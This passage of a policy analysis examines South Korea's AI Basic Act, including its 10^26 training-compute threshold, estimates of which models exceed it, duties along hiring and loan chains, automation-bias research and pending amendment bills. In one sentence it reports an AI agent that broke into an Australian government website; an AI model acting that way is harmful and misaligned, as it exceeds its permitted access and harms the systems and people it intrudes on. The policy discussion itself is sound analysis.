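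The ministry has partly addressed this problem. Its guideline recommends that suppliers consider affected persons in their user protection plans when a system doesn't directly affect its users. Park replies that the Act gives the ministry no basis for this, so companies can't know whether a court would follow the Act's wording or its apparent purpose.

Park also complains that the guideline asks developers to monitor systems in real time and collect feedback after release, although many have no contact with the people using them. A startup that resells hiring software has to try to assess the software's effects on applicants without knowing how each customer will use it. The customers know how they will use it, but they have no duties under the ministry's interpretation.

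The Council agreed with much of this in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, the national AI action plan, which it published with the ministry in February 2026. According to Item 34, the Act's regulatory provisions and draft rules were not clear, fair, workable or internationally consistent enough, and developers should have had more time between the final rules and the date they took effect. The Council first considered postponing the Act but chose a list of later corrections as a second-best solution, partly because a delay would have required negotiations with the Assembly.

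Item 34 proposes four changes to the Act:

- protect affected persons instead of users
- divide duties more clearly among those who develop, distribute and operate AI
- clarify how far developers are responsible for what others do with their AI
- improve the transparency duties

The Council also wants the ministry to revise its rules and guidelines without waiting for an amendment. It wants the ministry to state that general-purpose models are not high-impact AI, specify who is responsible when a company substantially changes a system or its purpose, and change duties based on the assumption that the developer of an open model can identify the companies using it. None of the proposals in Item 34 concerns the 10^26 threshold, but Park wants the ministry to reconsider it because the computation a model performs while answering questions now matters as much as its training.

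In the longer term, the Council would move away from a single law covering every field. It wants nine ministries and regulators, including those for labour, education, health and finance, to update their own laws for AI. The ministry would then lift overlapping duties under the AI Basic Act through the Decree's list of exemptions. This resembles ITIF's preference for rules made by specialised ministries, but ITIF would take away the Council's power to direct regulatory changes.

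Item 34 carries more weight than an ordinary policy paper because, as ITIF explains, Article 8 requires a ministry to draw up a plan when the Council recommends a change to a law or system. The science ministry has since set up a working group on amendments, and BSA (2026) wants the ministry to wait for that group.

The scholars' proposals resemble those of both industry and the rights groups, though sometimes only superficially. CCIA and Park both want to move duties from developers to deployers, but they define "deployer" differently. In CCIA's translation of the Act, a deployer is a company that offers products or services using someone else's AI. Park uses the word as the EU does, for an organisation that uses AI in its own work. For the hiring software, CCIA's request would put more duties on a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model and sells it, while Park would put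 some of those duties on the employer that buys it.

Park and the rights groups both want the law to protect affected persons, but the rights groups want stronger protection in the AI Basic Act itself, while Park would remove most of the duties that apply once a system is in use and leave that stage to the laws of each field. He would also consider limiting impact assessments to public bodies at first, so that the cost doesn't fall on every industry at once. Protecting job applicants at private companies would then be one of the Act's aims, but employers might not have to assess whether their software was fair. Whether applicants were better off would depend largely on how soon and how well the labour ministry updated its own law.

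### Three disputed questions

These disagreements leave three questions to settle:

- **Does the 10^26 test pick out the right systems?** CCIA and ITIF deny that training compute is a good guide to risk. The ministry keeps it as one of three conditions, and rights groups object to how few systems the law covers.
- **Does the high-impact track protect the people affected?** The ministry considers a narrow category sufficient for now. Rights groups want wider coverage and bans, while Park and the Council want to change whom the duties protect and who has to carry them out.
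- **Should a decree set these thresholds?** The ministry can amend the Decree quickly as AI changes. BSA wants the Assembly to settle the definition of high-impact AI and the division of responsibility in the Act, and the Council also thinks that some of the problems require an amendment.

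## Does the 10^26 test pick out the right systems?

The safety duties in Article 32 may not have applied to anyone when the Act took effect in January 2026. Jie (2026) reported that day, in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria.

Yet at least two American models seem to have passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a non-profit that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used about 3.8 × 10^26 to train GPT-4.5. Park cites both estimates but calls such figures speculative.

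### How both claims could be true

The most likely explanation is that the government applied all three tests, not just the compute test. GPT-4.5 was nearly a year old by then and no longer among OpenAI's best models. Grok 4 is a closer case. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability score. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Grok 4 147.4, compared with 150.3 for GPT-5.1, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer could make only a weak argument from these scores that Grok 4 no longer used cutting-edge technology, because its uncertainty range reaches almost to 150 and a system can use cutting-edge technology without being the best in the world.

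GPT-5 is harder to explain. It was clearly among the most advanced models, and OpenAI offered it to all ChatGPT users, so if it was outside Article 32, it probably failed the compute test. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4. That makes this explanation possible, but it doesn't establish that either model was below 10^26. If the explanation is correct, the government was right, but only because of an embarrassing flaw in the test, which excluded the most capable models while
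covering slightly less capable ones.

The government may instead have put no weight on outside estimates. When developers don't publish their totals, Epoch AI has to infer them. *Frontier training compute*, Poleg's chart based on Epoch AI's data, warns that these estimates are uncertain and may change. Still, both models would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than five times too high for Grok 4 and almost four times too high for GPT-4.5. The ministry's draft notice lets developers leave out computation that contributed little to a model's capabilities, but xAI would have to leave out four-fifths of Grok 4's total to get below the threshold.

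### Which models exceed the figure now

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one.

Those numbers count training runs, not products. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, counts as the same model as DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek made it by training V3 further. Article 32 applies to systems, so 30 training runs could produce many more than 30 systems that pass the compute test.

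There seems to be no published training compute total for the strongest models of late 2026. In an undated overview, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, but it also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If Grok 4 was on that trend in July 2025, the largest run in December 2026 would be around 5 × 10^27 operations, fifty times the Korean threshold.

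This is only an extrapolation, but the leading companies certainly have enough chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 and used roughly half of it for research and training. If 850,000 H100s each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would reach 10^26 in three and a half days. A tenth as many would take five weeks.

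GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are therefore probably above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave them capability scores of 166 and 164 in September, far above Grok 4's, so they would have passed the technology test too. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, so GPT-6 Astra would very likely pass the impact test. The government's January statement is probably out of date.

Less is known about Chinese models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That gap makes it harder for Chinese companies to match the biggest American training runs. But 20,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about five months, so a shortage of chips doesn't show that every Chinese model is below the threshold.

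Korean models are almost certainly still below the 10^26 threshold. The ministry runs a national foundation model project in which teams compete for state support and are evaluated every six months. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that all four models the teams developed in the first half of 2026 are on Epoch AI's list of notable models, but a model can be on that list with far less compute than the threshold. SK Telecom, LG and Upstage passed the second evaluation in August, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKT, LG, and Upstage Pass Second Evaluation of Proprietary AI Foundation Model* (2026).

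LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0, released on 31 July, is the largest Korean model by number of parameters, with 750 billion. If it used all of them for every token, training on 22 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold. It is very unlikely to have done so with the chips available. In July the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that the state was supplying each team with 753 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the iNews24 article *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"* (서, 2026).

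If each B200 sustains 9 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed at a common level of precision, a team would perform about 10^25 operations in six months and need more than four and a half years to reach 10^26. Lower precision might halve the time, and teams may also have their own chips, but a team would need about ten times as much computing power to reach the threshold within one six-month stage.

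| Model | Training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Above 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | About 3.8 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Probably well above 10^26 | Past growth and the chips available |
| Leading Chinese models (2026) | Unclear | Capacity alone doesn't settle it |
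| Models in the Korean national project (2026) | Probably around 10^25 or less | The chips the state supplies |

CCIA's complaint that the threshold mostly affects American developers is therefore right for now, at least in comparison with Korean ones. The government is trying to change that. Bae said in July that with about 10,000 B200s Korea could match Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and plan intrusions at an expert level. By the calculation above, that many chips would reach 10^26 in a little over four months.

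In September Bae included a national frontier model in the government's plans, according to the ETNews article *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026). Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential AI council, was less confident about the existing project. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that he called for a review of whether it was still viable and how Korea could narrow the gap with frontier models. If a larger project goes ahead, the ministry may fund the first Korean model that its own safety rules cover.

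### Compliance so far

Neither the ministry nor any developer appears to have announced a submission under Article 32. In mid-November 김 described the duty to send results to the Minister but named no company that had sent them.

Developers may still be complying with the law, because they don't have to publish their results and have three months to submit them. GPT-6 Astra was out by mid-September, so if it met all three tests at release, its results would be due around mid-December. Earlier models that met the tests would have had earlier deadlines.

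If a developer says nothing, the public can't tell whether it has complied, decided that its system is exempt, or ignored the rule. The ministry may not know either, at least while the grace period suspends most investigations. Jie reports that officials may extend that period, depending on international standards and market conditions. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can at least check whether one exists.

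### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler made the standard case for compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, but can't run benchmarks or safety tests until the model exists. An inspector could also check the total against hardware records. Developers can't easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because they would usually get a weaker model.

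Later evidence supports a general link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI (2025) calls compute a useful proxy because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks.

A compute threshold also spares small companies. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost around 140 million dollars at two dollars an hour. No ordinary startup could pay that for a training run, but it is a small sum for a leading developer. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars, about 70 times as much, on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

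Heim and Koessler proposed compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination, and thought it should not determine by itself what precautions a developer must take. Korea's rule resembles this, since two further tests follow the compute test. But the developer examines its own model, and nobody has to review its conclusion.

### What the count misses

Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones and argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly for a fixed figure. She wanted governments to update any threshold they did adopt as the technology changed, and to use it alongside other measures of risk.

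Later models have mostly supported her view of the fixed figure. DeepSeek reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, or 3% of the Korean threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3, performed nearly as well as the best American reasoning models available when it was released in January 2025.

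Grok 4 is the opposite example of the same weakness. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements in training methods that other companies had made. Those companies ran many experiments to find better methods before starting an expensive final run. The experiments use a lot of compute, but much of it goes into other models and probably wouldn't count towards the final model's total, even though their findings can make each operation in the final run more productive.

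Compute that a model uses after training doesn't count toward the threshold, yet a model's results often improve when a developer or user lets it reason for longer, try several answers or check its own work. Park's case for reconsidering the threshold relies on a 2025 study by Snell and colleagues, who found that a small model with extra time to answer could outperform one 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of compute. The study supports Park's view that the threshold misses something important, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning can fully replace training.

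The omission matters more each year because companies increasingly use models as agents that work through long tasks. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity. However, counting the computation used to run a model toward the threshold would be hard, because users decide how long the model works on a problem. A developer can't know the total before release, and the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

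Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses that model's answers to train a second one, with 20 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens. The second run takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the ministry counts only that run, the small model is far below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model above it.

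The ministry could add the large model's training compute to the small model's total. This would work if one company trained both models, but a company that buys answers from a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used. Bae acknowledged in September that the government needs to prepare for disputes over distillation, but did not say how.

Avoiding Article 32 through distillation usually means settling for a weaker model than the original. But the original may run only on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw access. If the distilled model keeps most of the original's ability to break into computers and anyone can download it, it could be more dangerous than the original.

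Secrecy is a weaker objection to counting operations. Developers know or can estimate their own totals, so they can apply the rule without publishing them, but outsiders can't check whether they have applied it correctly.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes wrong in two ways. Epoch AI's central projection is that 235 models will exceed 10^26 by 2030, and it concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. Better training methods will also let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Raising the threshold to limit the number of models covered would miss more of these efficient models, while lowering it to include them would cover even more models in total.

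### Whether the other two tests repair the figure

The technology and impact tests solve the first of these problems fairly well. Most of those 235 models will be well behind the leaders by 2030 and so fail the technology test, and the impact test will exclude some of the rest. Korea can therefore leave its threshold at 10^26 for longer than a government that relies on compute alone.

They can only remove systems from Article 32, so they cannot bring in efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. The Korean ministry has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU's compute threshold.

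The government intends to develop a specialised security model before the end of 2026 by training a domestic foundation model intensively on security data. At 753 B200s per team, its training compute will almost certainly be below the threshold. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses can help criminals exploit them as well as help banks repair them. If the developer offers the model to banks and other companies, the Act's exemption for national defence and security wouldn't apply, but Article 32 wouldn't apply either.

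A Korean equivalent of Mythos might also fall below the 10^26 threshold. If 10,000 B200s are enough, as Bae suggests, a three-month training run would use about 7 × 10^25 operations. Bae was asking for money at the time, so he may have underestimated how many chips the project needs. But if he is right, a developer could build a model with expert hacking skills and owe no safety duties for it.

The extra tests also lose some of the advantages of a compute threshold. A developer can calculate before training whether it will exceed 10^26 operations, but it can only guess how many people will use the model and for what, and its guess may be self-serving. A company that could hardly deny using 2 × 10^26 operations could still argue that its model's effects won't be widespread.

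The ministry could keep the tests and solve much of this problem by requiring every developer above 10^26 to notify it and justify any claim to be exempt. It would then know which large models exist and could question weak claims. It would still need another way to regulate dangerous models below the threshold.

### The Kim Sung-won bill

Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other legislators introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that might provide one. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The iNews24 article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes it as one of nine bills to amend the Act that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August.

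The sponsors argue that powerful new models have made threats to national security and public safety real, and that the Act contains only general rules on high-impact AI. They want a cyber threat response system to protect critical infrastructure and the public. Their description of the Act omits Article 32, which requires developers to manage the risks of very large systems. The omission barely weakens their argument, because Article 32 covers few systems and has no specific rules on cyberattacks.

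As 안 describes the bill, designation would depend on the danger a model poses. The state could then cover an efficient or distilled model that the compute test misses. Some of these models would still not be covered, because the grounds for designation are narrower than the impact test in Article 32. For example, a model that systematically discriminated against one group could seriously harm fundamental rights without threatening national security or public safety.

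The state would also have to find out that a model is dangerous. Article 32 doesn't require developers of models below 10^26 to send the ministry test results, so officials would depend on their own testing, warnings from other governments or news of an attack. With open models, they would have to act before release. LG published K-EXAONE 2.0 on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can download models, under a licence that allows commercial use. If the state designated such a model a month after release, it could impose duties on the developer but couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

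Another of the nine bills would regulate what a system can do once it is in use. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and eleven colleagues proposed on 25 June that operators should set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. This might prevent incidents like the one 김 reports in Australia, where OpenAI told the government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. An agent's access to other systems can matter more in such a case than the compute used to train it.

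On 7 August all nine bills were at an early stage, two of them open for public comment and seven before the National Assembly's science committee.

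## Does the high-impact track protect the people affected?

In Park's hiring example, software passes from a developer through a reseller to a company that uses it to screen job applicants. Only that company deals with the applicants. It has duties under the EU AI Act but none under the AI Basic Act as the Korean ministry interprets it.

### Who owes what in the hiring chain

| Party | EU AI Act | AI Basic Act, on the ministry's reading |
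|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider: manages risks and builds the software so that people can oversee it | Operator of both kinds: takes the high-impact measures, mainly for the user's benefit |
| Reseller | Distributor: checks the marking and paperwork, and doesn't pass on software that breaks the rules | Operator of the second kind: arranges oversight, keeps documents, tries to assess the impact on rights |
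| Recruiting company | Deployer: monitors the software, has people oversee it, tells applicants about it | User: has no duties, and the suppliers must notify and protect it |
| Applicant | Affected person: hears about the AI from the employer and can ask it for an explanation | Affected person: nobody has to tell them about the AI |

The advance notice is the clearest example of the problem. Article 31 requires the supplier to tell its user that the product relies on high-impact AI. Here the user is the company that bought the software, and it already knew the product used AI because it was advertised that way. The applicant learns that a program ranked them only if the company chooses to tell them.

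The suppliers need a plan for explaining the tool's scores to the company, but the company doesn't have to pass the explanation on to applicants either. Article 3 lets affected persons ask for an explanation, but an applicant who doesn't know about the software is unlikely to ask, and Article 43 sets no fine for ignoring a request.

The EU's advantage is still theoretical, since its duties for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027. Even then, most private employers won't have to assess these systems' effect on fundamental rights.

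### Why employers have no duties

Park attributes the ministry's reading to worry about the burden on industry as a whole. Companies of every kind use AI to recruit, keep accounts and answer customers. If using AI were enough to make a company an operator, the Act would regulate much of the economy.

The ministry avoided this without amending the Act. Article 2's definition of the second kind of operator mentions both providing and using AI, and the ministry's guideline emphasizes "providing". The guideline excludes companies that use AI internally to develop what their own business needs, and those that sell the results of using AI. An agency that makes a poster with an image generator and sells it is therefore not an operator.

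There is a reasonable case for placing the duties on the developer rather than on the business using its tool. A restaurant that hires two waiters a year through a rented screening tool couldn't write a useful risk management plan, while the developer can correct a bias once for all its customers. But the developer can't see whether the restaurant's manager reads the applications or just takes the top two names.

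In a guideline, the ministry recommends that suppliers consider affected persons. This applies to hiring software, because the AI doesn't directly affect the company that buys it. The ministry also asks developers to try to assess whether affected persons' rights are protected, and recommends taking their opinions into account every three or six months.

For the hiring software, this means the developer should find out at least twice a year what job applicants think of it. Neither the developer nor the reseller has a list of applicants. The employer has one, but it has no duty to share it and good privacy reasons not to. The developer could still survey volunteers or talk to a job seekers' group, which might reveal something. Park thinks the recommendation to seek applicants' views has no basis in the Act.

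A court might read "user" broadly enough to include the applicant, but the Act defines users and affected persons separately. Park also recounts a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court cancelled a regulator's sanctions on Facebook. The company had rerouted network connections in a way that made the service worse for Korean users, but the court found that this wasn't the harm to users that the telecommunications statute prohibited. The case concerned a penalty under a different law, so it is only weak evidence that judges would hold the ministry to the wording of the AI Basic Act.

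### A bank that builds its own model

김 reports that Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee raised a harder case at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. In this case, a bank develops its own AI and uses it to decide on loans. The bank provides customers with loans, and the AI never leaves the bank, so the bank could argue that it provides no AI, isn't an operator and doesn't have to tell applicants that AI is assessing them. Kang asked for clearer rules so that nobody could read the Act this way, but didn't say that such banks are exempt.

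The wording leaves a lot of room for the bank's argument. The first kind of operator develops and provides AI, but the bank provides its model to nobody. The second kind uses AI that a developer provides, but no outside developer provides this model. The bank might therefore be neither kind, even if a court accepted Park's view that the second kind means a deployer.

A company could also rely on an exception to the notice duty. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026), the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains that operators needn't give notice of AI they use only for internal work. Lee adds that a company doesn't become an operator merely because its staff summarise documents with AI. A loan decision, however, affects someone outside the company and can lead to them losing their home. Lee wants companies to look more closely at AI that assesses loans.

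The best argument against the bank is that Article 2 names loan assessment as an example of high-impact AI. Lenders assess loans, so the legislators presumably had them in mind. The bank could answer that the entry still applies to loan software that one company sells to another. That is true, but the bank's reading would favor banks that can afford to build their own software.

The EU AI Act avoids this because a company that develops a high-risk system for its own use counts as a provider. The bank would also be a deployer and would have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, since that duty covers credit scoring by private lenders.

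The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, hasn't asked for the bank's exemption. It announced 19 requests to the ministry on 29 October. According to the Busan Ilbo, the first was for clearer treatment of in-house AI, especially where a holding company and its affiliates share a system but are separate legal entities. The federation wants different treatment only for in-house AI that isn't high-impact, so the ministry could grant that request and still confirm that the Act covers a bank's loan model.

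Another of the 19 requests would make things worse for affected persons. Operators of high-impact AI must publicly display the main points of their plans. The federation wants to replace this with a duty on developers to give the information to companies that build services on their AI. Those companies need it, because developers now only have to make an effort to cooperate. But the public display is the only place where a rejected applicant could read how a supplier manages risk, and the ministry could require both the display and the disclosure to companies.

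### Whether a human signature removes the risk

The ministry's guideline covers hiring only if it is fully automated. This makes sense if the people involved in hiring decisions usually catch the software's mistakes, but several studies give reasons to doubt that they do.

Wilson and colleagues tested this for hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that favoured no race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants had little to lose by following the AI. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care.

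Experts also follow bad advice on questions that have a right answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
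| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| A great deal | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

People also overrule good advice, so a recruiter who departs from a score isn't necessarily correcting it. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average.

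Suppose that hiring software gives low scores to 100 suitable applicants, and a recruiter who reviews every application corrects a quarter of these errors, roughly the rate for the moderately experienced radiologists. The other 75 applicants are still rejected, yet the recruiter's review may free the supplier from all of its high-impact duties. Recruiters may correct errors at a quite different rate from radiologists, but even if they corrected half, 50 suitable applicants would be rejected.

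For loans, the guideline's test is whether AI significantly affects the review, which fits this evidence better. This test is also harder to apply because, as Kang points out, if staff consult an AI score, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result.

A company can partly measure whether recruiters check the software's scores by recording how often they depart from them and by inserting test applications with deliberately wrong scores to see who notices. If recruiters overturn one score in 200, either the software is very good or they aren't checking it carefully. Lee Geun-woo's warning about systems with only an "approve" button is a lawyer's opinion, not a finding, but such records would show whether it applies to a particular company.

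At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service warned that checking an AI agent's actions afterward may be too late, while requiring a person to approve every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. In hiring, that could mean having a person review rejections before the company sends them.

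### Questions to the ministry

The ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, according to ETNews. The largest group, 212, were about transparency. Another 117, about a quarter of the total, were about whether an AI system was high-impact.

That is a lot of questions about a category that, according to the ministry, contains hardly anything besides Level 4 cars. Few of the people asking can have been making such cars. Many companies evidently either don't know about the ministry's narrow reading or don't want to rely on it. However, a few companies that asked repeatedly could have raised the count, since it measures queries.

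Formal confirmations under Article 33 would reveal more, but the ministry doesn't appear to have published how many operators have applied or what it decided. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any supplier of hiring or loan software has had to accept the high-impact duties. Even short anonymous summaries of the decisions would help other companies and let rights groups check how the ministry treats systems with some human involvement.

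Few people do this work. *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토"* (최, 2026) reports that the National Information Society Agency, which drafted the guideline on high-impact status, has eight people working on high-impact AI, all of whom have other duties. The agency's plan puts the share of this work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the eight amount to 2.4 full-time staff. Kim Sun-min, a legislator from the Rebuilding Korea Party, raised this at a parliamentary audit on 15 October, and the head of the agency promised to consider hiring more.

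The Seoul Shinmun reported in September that the government would make the high-impact criteria more specific by the first half of 2027. The ministerial notice on operator duties is late. The ministry gave advance notice of it in March but hadn't issued it by the end of October.

### The Jeon Jong-deok bill

Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other legislators want to extend the high-impact category to AI that affects people who already have a job. According to 안, their bill would add AI that significantly affects decisions about job placement, work allocation and personnel management. It covers employees and others who provide labour, probably including couriers who get their work through an app. The sponsors argue that such AI can lead to excessive control of workers and threaten their job security.

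Some of these uses may already be high-impact, but Kang considers it unclear how the entry on hiring and loans applies to other personnel decisions, a question the bill would settle.

It would not settle who has the duties. If a factory buys software to assign shifts, the ministry's interpretation makes the factory the user, and the supplier owes the workers little. If the factory builds the software itself, it can make the same argument as Kang's bank. Couriers might have a stronger claim because they receive their assignments through the platform's app. They could argue that they are users of an AI service and that the platform is an operator.

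The bill's wording doesn't require full automation. But neither does the Act's wording on hiring, and the ministry's guideline narrowed that anyway.

Other laws also protect employees more than applicants. In *인공지능의 노동법 이슈와 정책 과제*, Yang Seung-yeop of the Korea Labor Institute explains that Korean labour law sets many conditions for transfers, discipline and dismissal, including proper justification. An employee can challenge a dismissal for failing to meet these conditions, whether or not the employer used AI. Yang thinks a person has to make the final decision, because nobody seriously claims that AI can make such legal and moral judgments. For job seekers, Yang can only propose new measures, such as a right to know how AI is used, bias audits and feedback on the result.

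### Whether other laws already protect the loan applicant

Defenders of a narrow category can reply that affected persons don't need the AI Basic Act because privacy, consumer and sectoral laws already protect them. Park partly agrees, and wants each field's own laws to govern how organisations use AI. Kang's bank is a good test of this reply.

Privacy law gives the applicant some protection. According to the law firm Hwawoo, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act has covered decisions that a fully automated system makes by processing personal data since 15 March 2024. People may refuse such a decision or ask for an explanation if it significantly affects their rights or duties. These rights apply against whoever handles the data, so the bank can't avoid them by saying that it provides no AI. The right to an explanation is probably more useful to the applicant, because refusing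 the decision doesn't get them a loan.

But the rights apply only to fully automated decisions. If a loan officer signs every refusal, the bank can say a person made the decision, even if the officer followed the model in all of the last thousand cases.

The Credit Information Act, the sectoral law closest to the case, has the same weakness. It lets people ask a lender whether it assessed them automatically and what main criteria it used, but it counts an assessment as automated only if no employee takes part.

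| How the bank decides | AI Basic Act | Privacy and credit law |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses the loan by itself | High-impact, but the bank may deny being an operator | The applicant can ask for an explanation |
| An officer signs and almost always follows the model | Probably high-impact, but the bank may deny being an operator | The bank can argue that the rights don't apply |
| An officer decides and treats the score as one factor | Depends on how much the score matters | The rights probably don't apply |

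The reply is therefore right about the first row and weak on the second, where the evidence on human review is most concerning. Because the guideline on loans covers the AI's influence as well as whether a person took part, the AI Basic Act could help there, but only if the bank counts as an operator.

Consumer law adds less. Park cites the E-Commerce Act and the Network Act as existing protection for people who subscribe to AI services. These acts would help someone with a complaint about a paid chatbot, but not someone refused a loan by a bank, who hasn't subscribed to an AI service.

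An applicant could also sue for damages, but would have to show that the model was at fault and caused the refusal. This is difficult for someone who doesn't know a model was used. Jeong thinks the AI Basic Act deals too little with compensation, and wants a discussion of how to connect it with existing liability rules and insurance. Jeong also wants the economic and social effects assessed before the Assembly adds any new regulation.

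People who deal with the state will soon have somewhat better protection. Park notes that from 28 February 2027, a separate statute on AI in public administration will require public bodies to assess the impact of the AI they use. This will cover AI used to decide applications for public benefits, but the AI a private bank uses to decide applications may still go unassessed.

On 6 November, the presidential AI council adopted the principle that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, as reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Either of two amendments could work for the loan applicant. The Assembly could extend the rights in privacy law to decisions that AI significantly influences, the test that the ministry's guideline already uses for loans. This would cover the bank whether or not it provides AI. Or the Assembly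 could adopt Park's proposal to require organisations using AI to tell affected persons about it. That amendment would also have to cover organisations that build the AI themselves, or Kang's bank could make the same argument again.

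## Should the thresholds be set by decree?

The National Assembly left much more to decree for the compute threshold than for the high-impact category. The articles that Park translates and the definition in Article 2 divide decisions between statute and decree as follows.

| Where the rule is | Compute track | High-impact track |
|---|---|---|
| The Act | What to count, and the duties | Ten fields, the test of significance and five measures |
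| The Decree | The whole figure | Any further fields, the procedure for confirmation, how operators take the measures, which measures under other laws are equivalent, and how to assess impact |
| Ministerial notice | How developers carry out and report their duties | Details of the measures, which the Minister may only recommend |
| Guidelines | Advice on the safety duties | Standards and examples of high-impact AI |

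If the President repealed the Decree, Article 32 would apply to nobody, because there would be no compute threshold to meet. AI in the ten fields would still be high-impact, because the Act itself lists those fields.

The ministry can also raise or lower the compute threshold. It could propose 10^28 operations, which would exempt nearly every developer, or 10^24, which would cover many of them. But it can only add fields to the high-impact category, not remove them.

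But the ministry can change only the number, not what developers count toward it. Article 32 refers to computation for learning, so a decree could not add the computation a model uses while answering questions, which Park considers as important as training. A decree also could not replace compute with a test of capabilities, which CCIA would prefer. The compute measure may go out of date before the number does, and the Assembly would have to amend the statute to change it.

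### From draft to signature

To make or amend a decree, the ministry drafts a text, consults other ministries, and then publishes the draft for comment, normally for at least 40 days. Officials outside the ministry review any new burdens on business, and the Ministry of Government Legislation checks the draft against the Act. The cabinet deliberates on the draft before the President signs it.

The National Assembly doesn't vote on decrees. Its committee can object that a decree departs from the Act, and the government has to respond but doesn't have to change the decree. Legislators can still influence a decree informally. Park reports that the ministry put one of the labelling rules in the Decree at the direction of the science committee's chair. The rule requires a visible or audible notice alongside any machine-readable mark, and Park sees no good reason for it.

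The ministry launched its drafting task force on 15 January 2025, six days before the government promulgated the Act. The ministry published its first draft of the Decree on 8 September, and the President signed the final text 135 days later, just over a year after the task force launched.

### The case for delegation

The best argument for leaving the figure to a decree is that AI changes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 1.8 in 135 days. It would grow by a factor of about 275 over the three and a half years between the first Korean AI bill and the vote on the Act, so a figure that legislators chose at the start would have been useless by the end.

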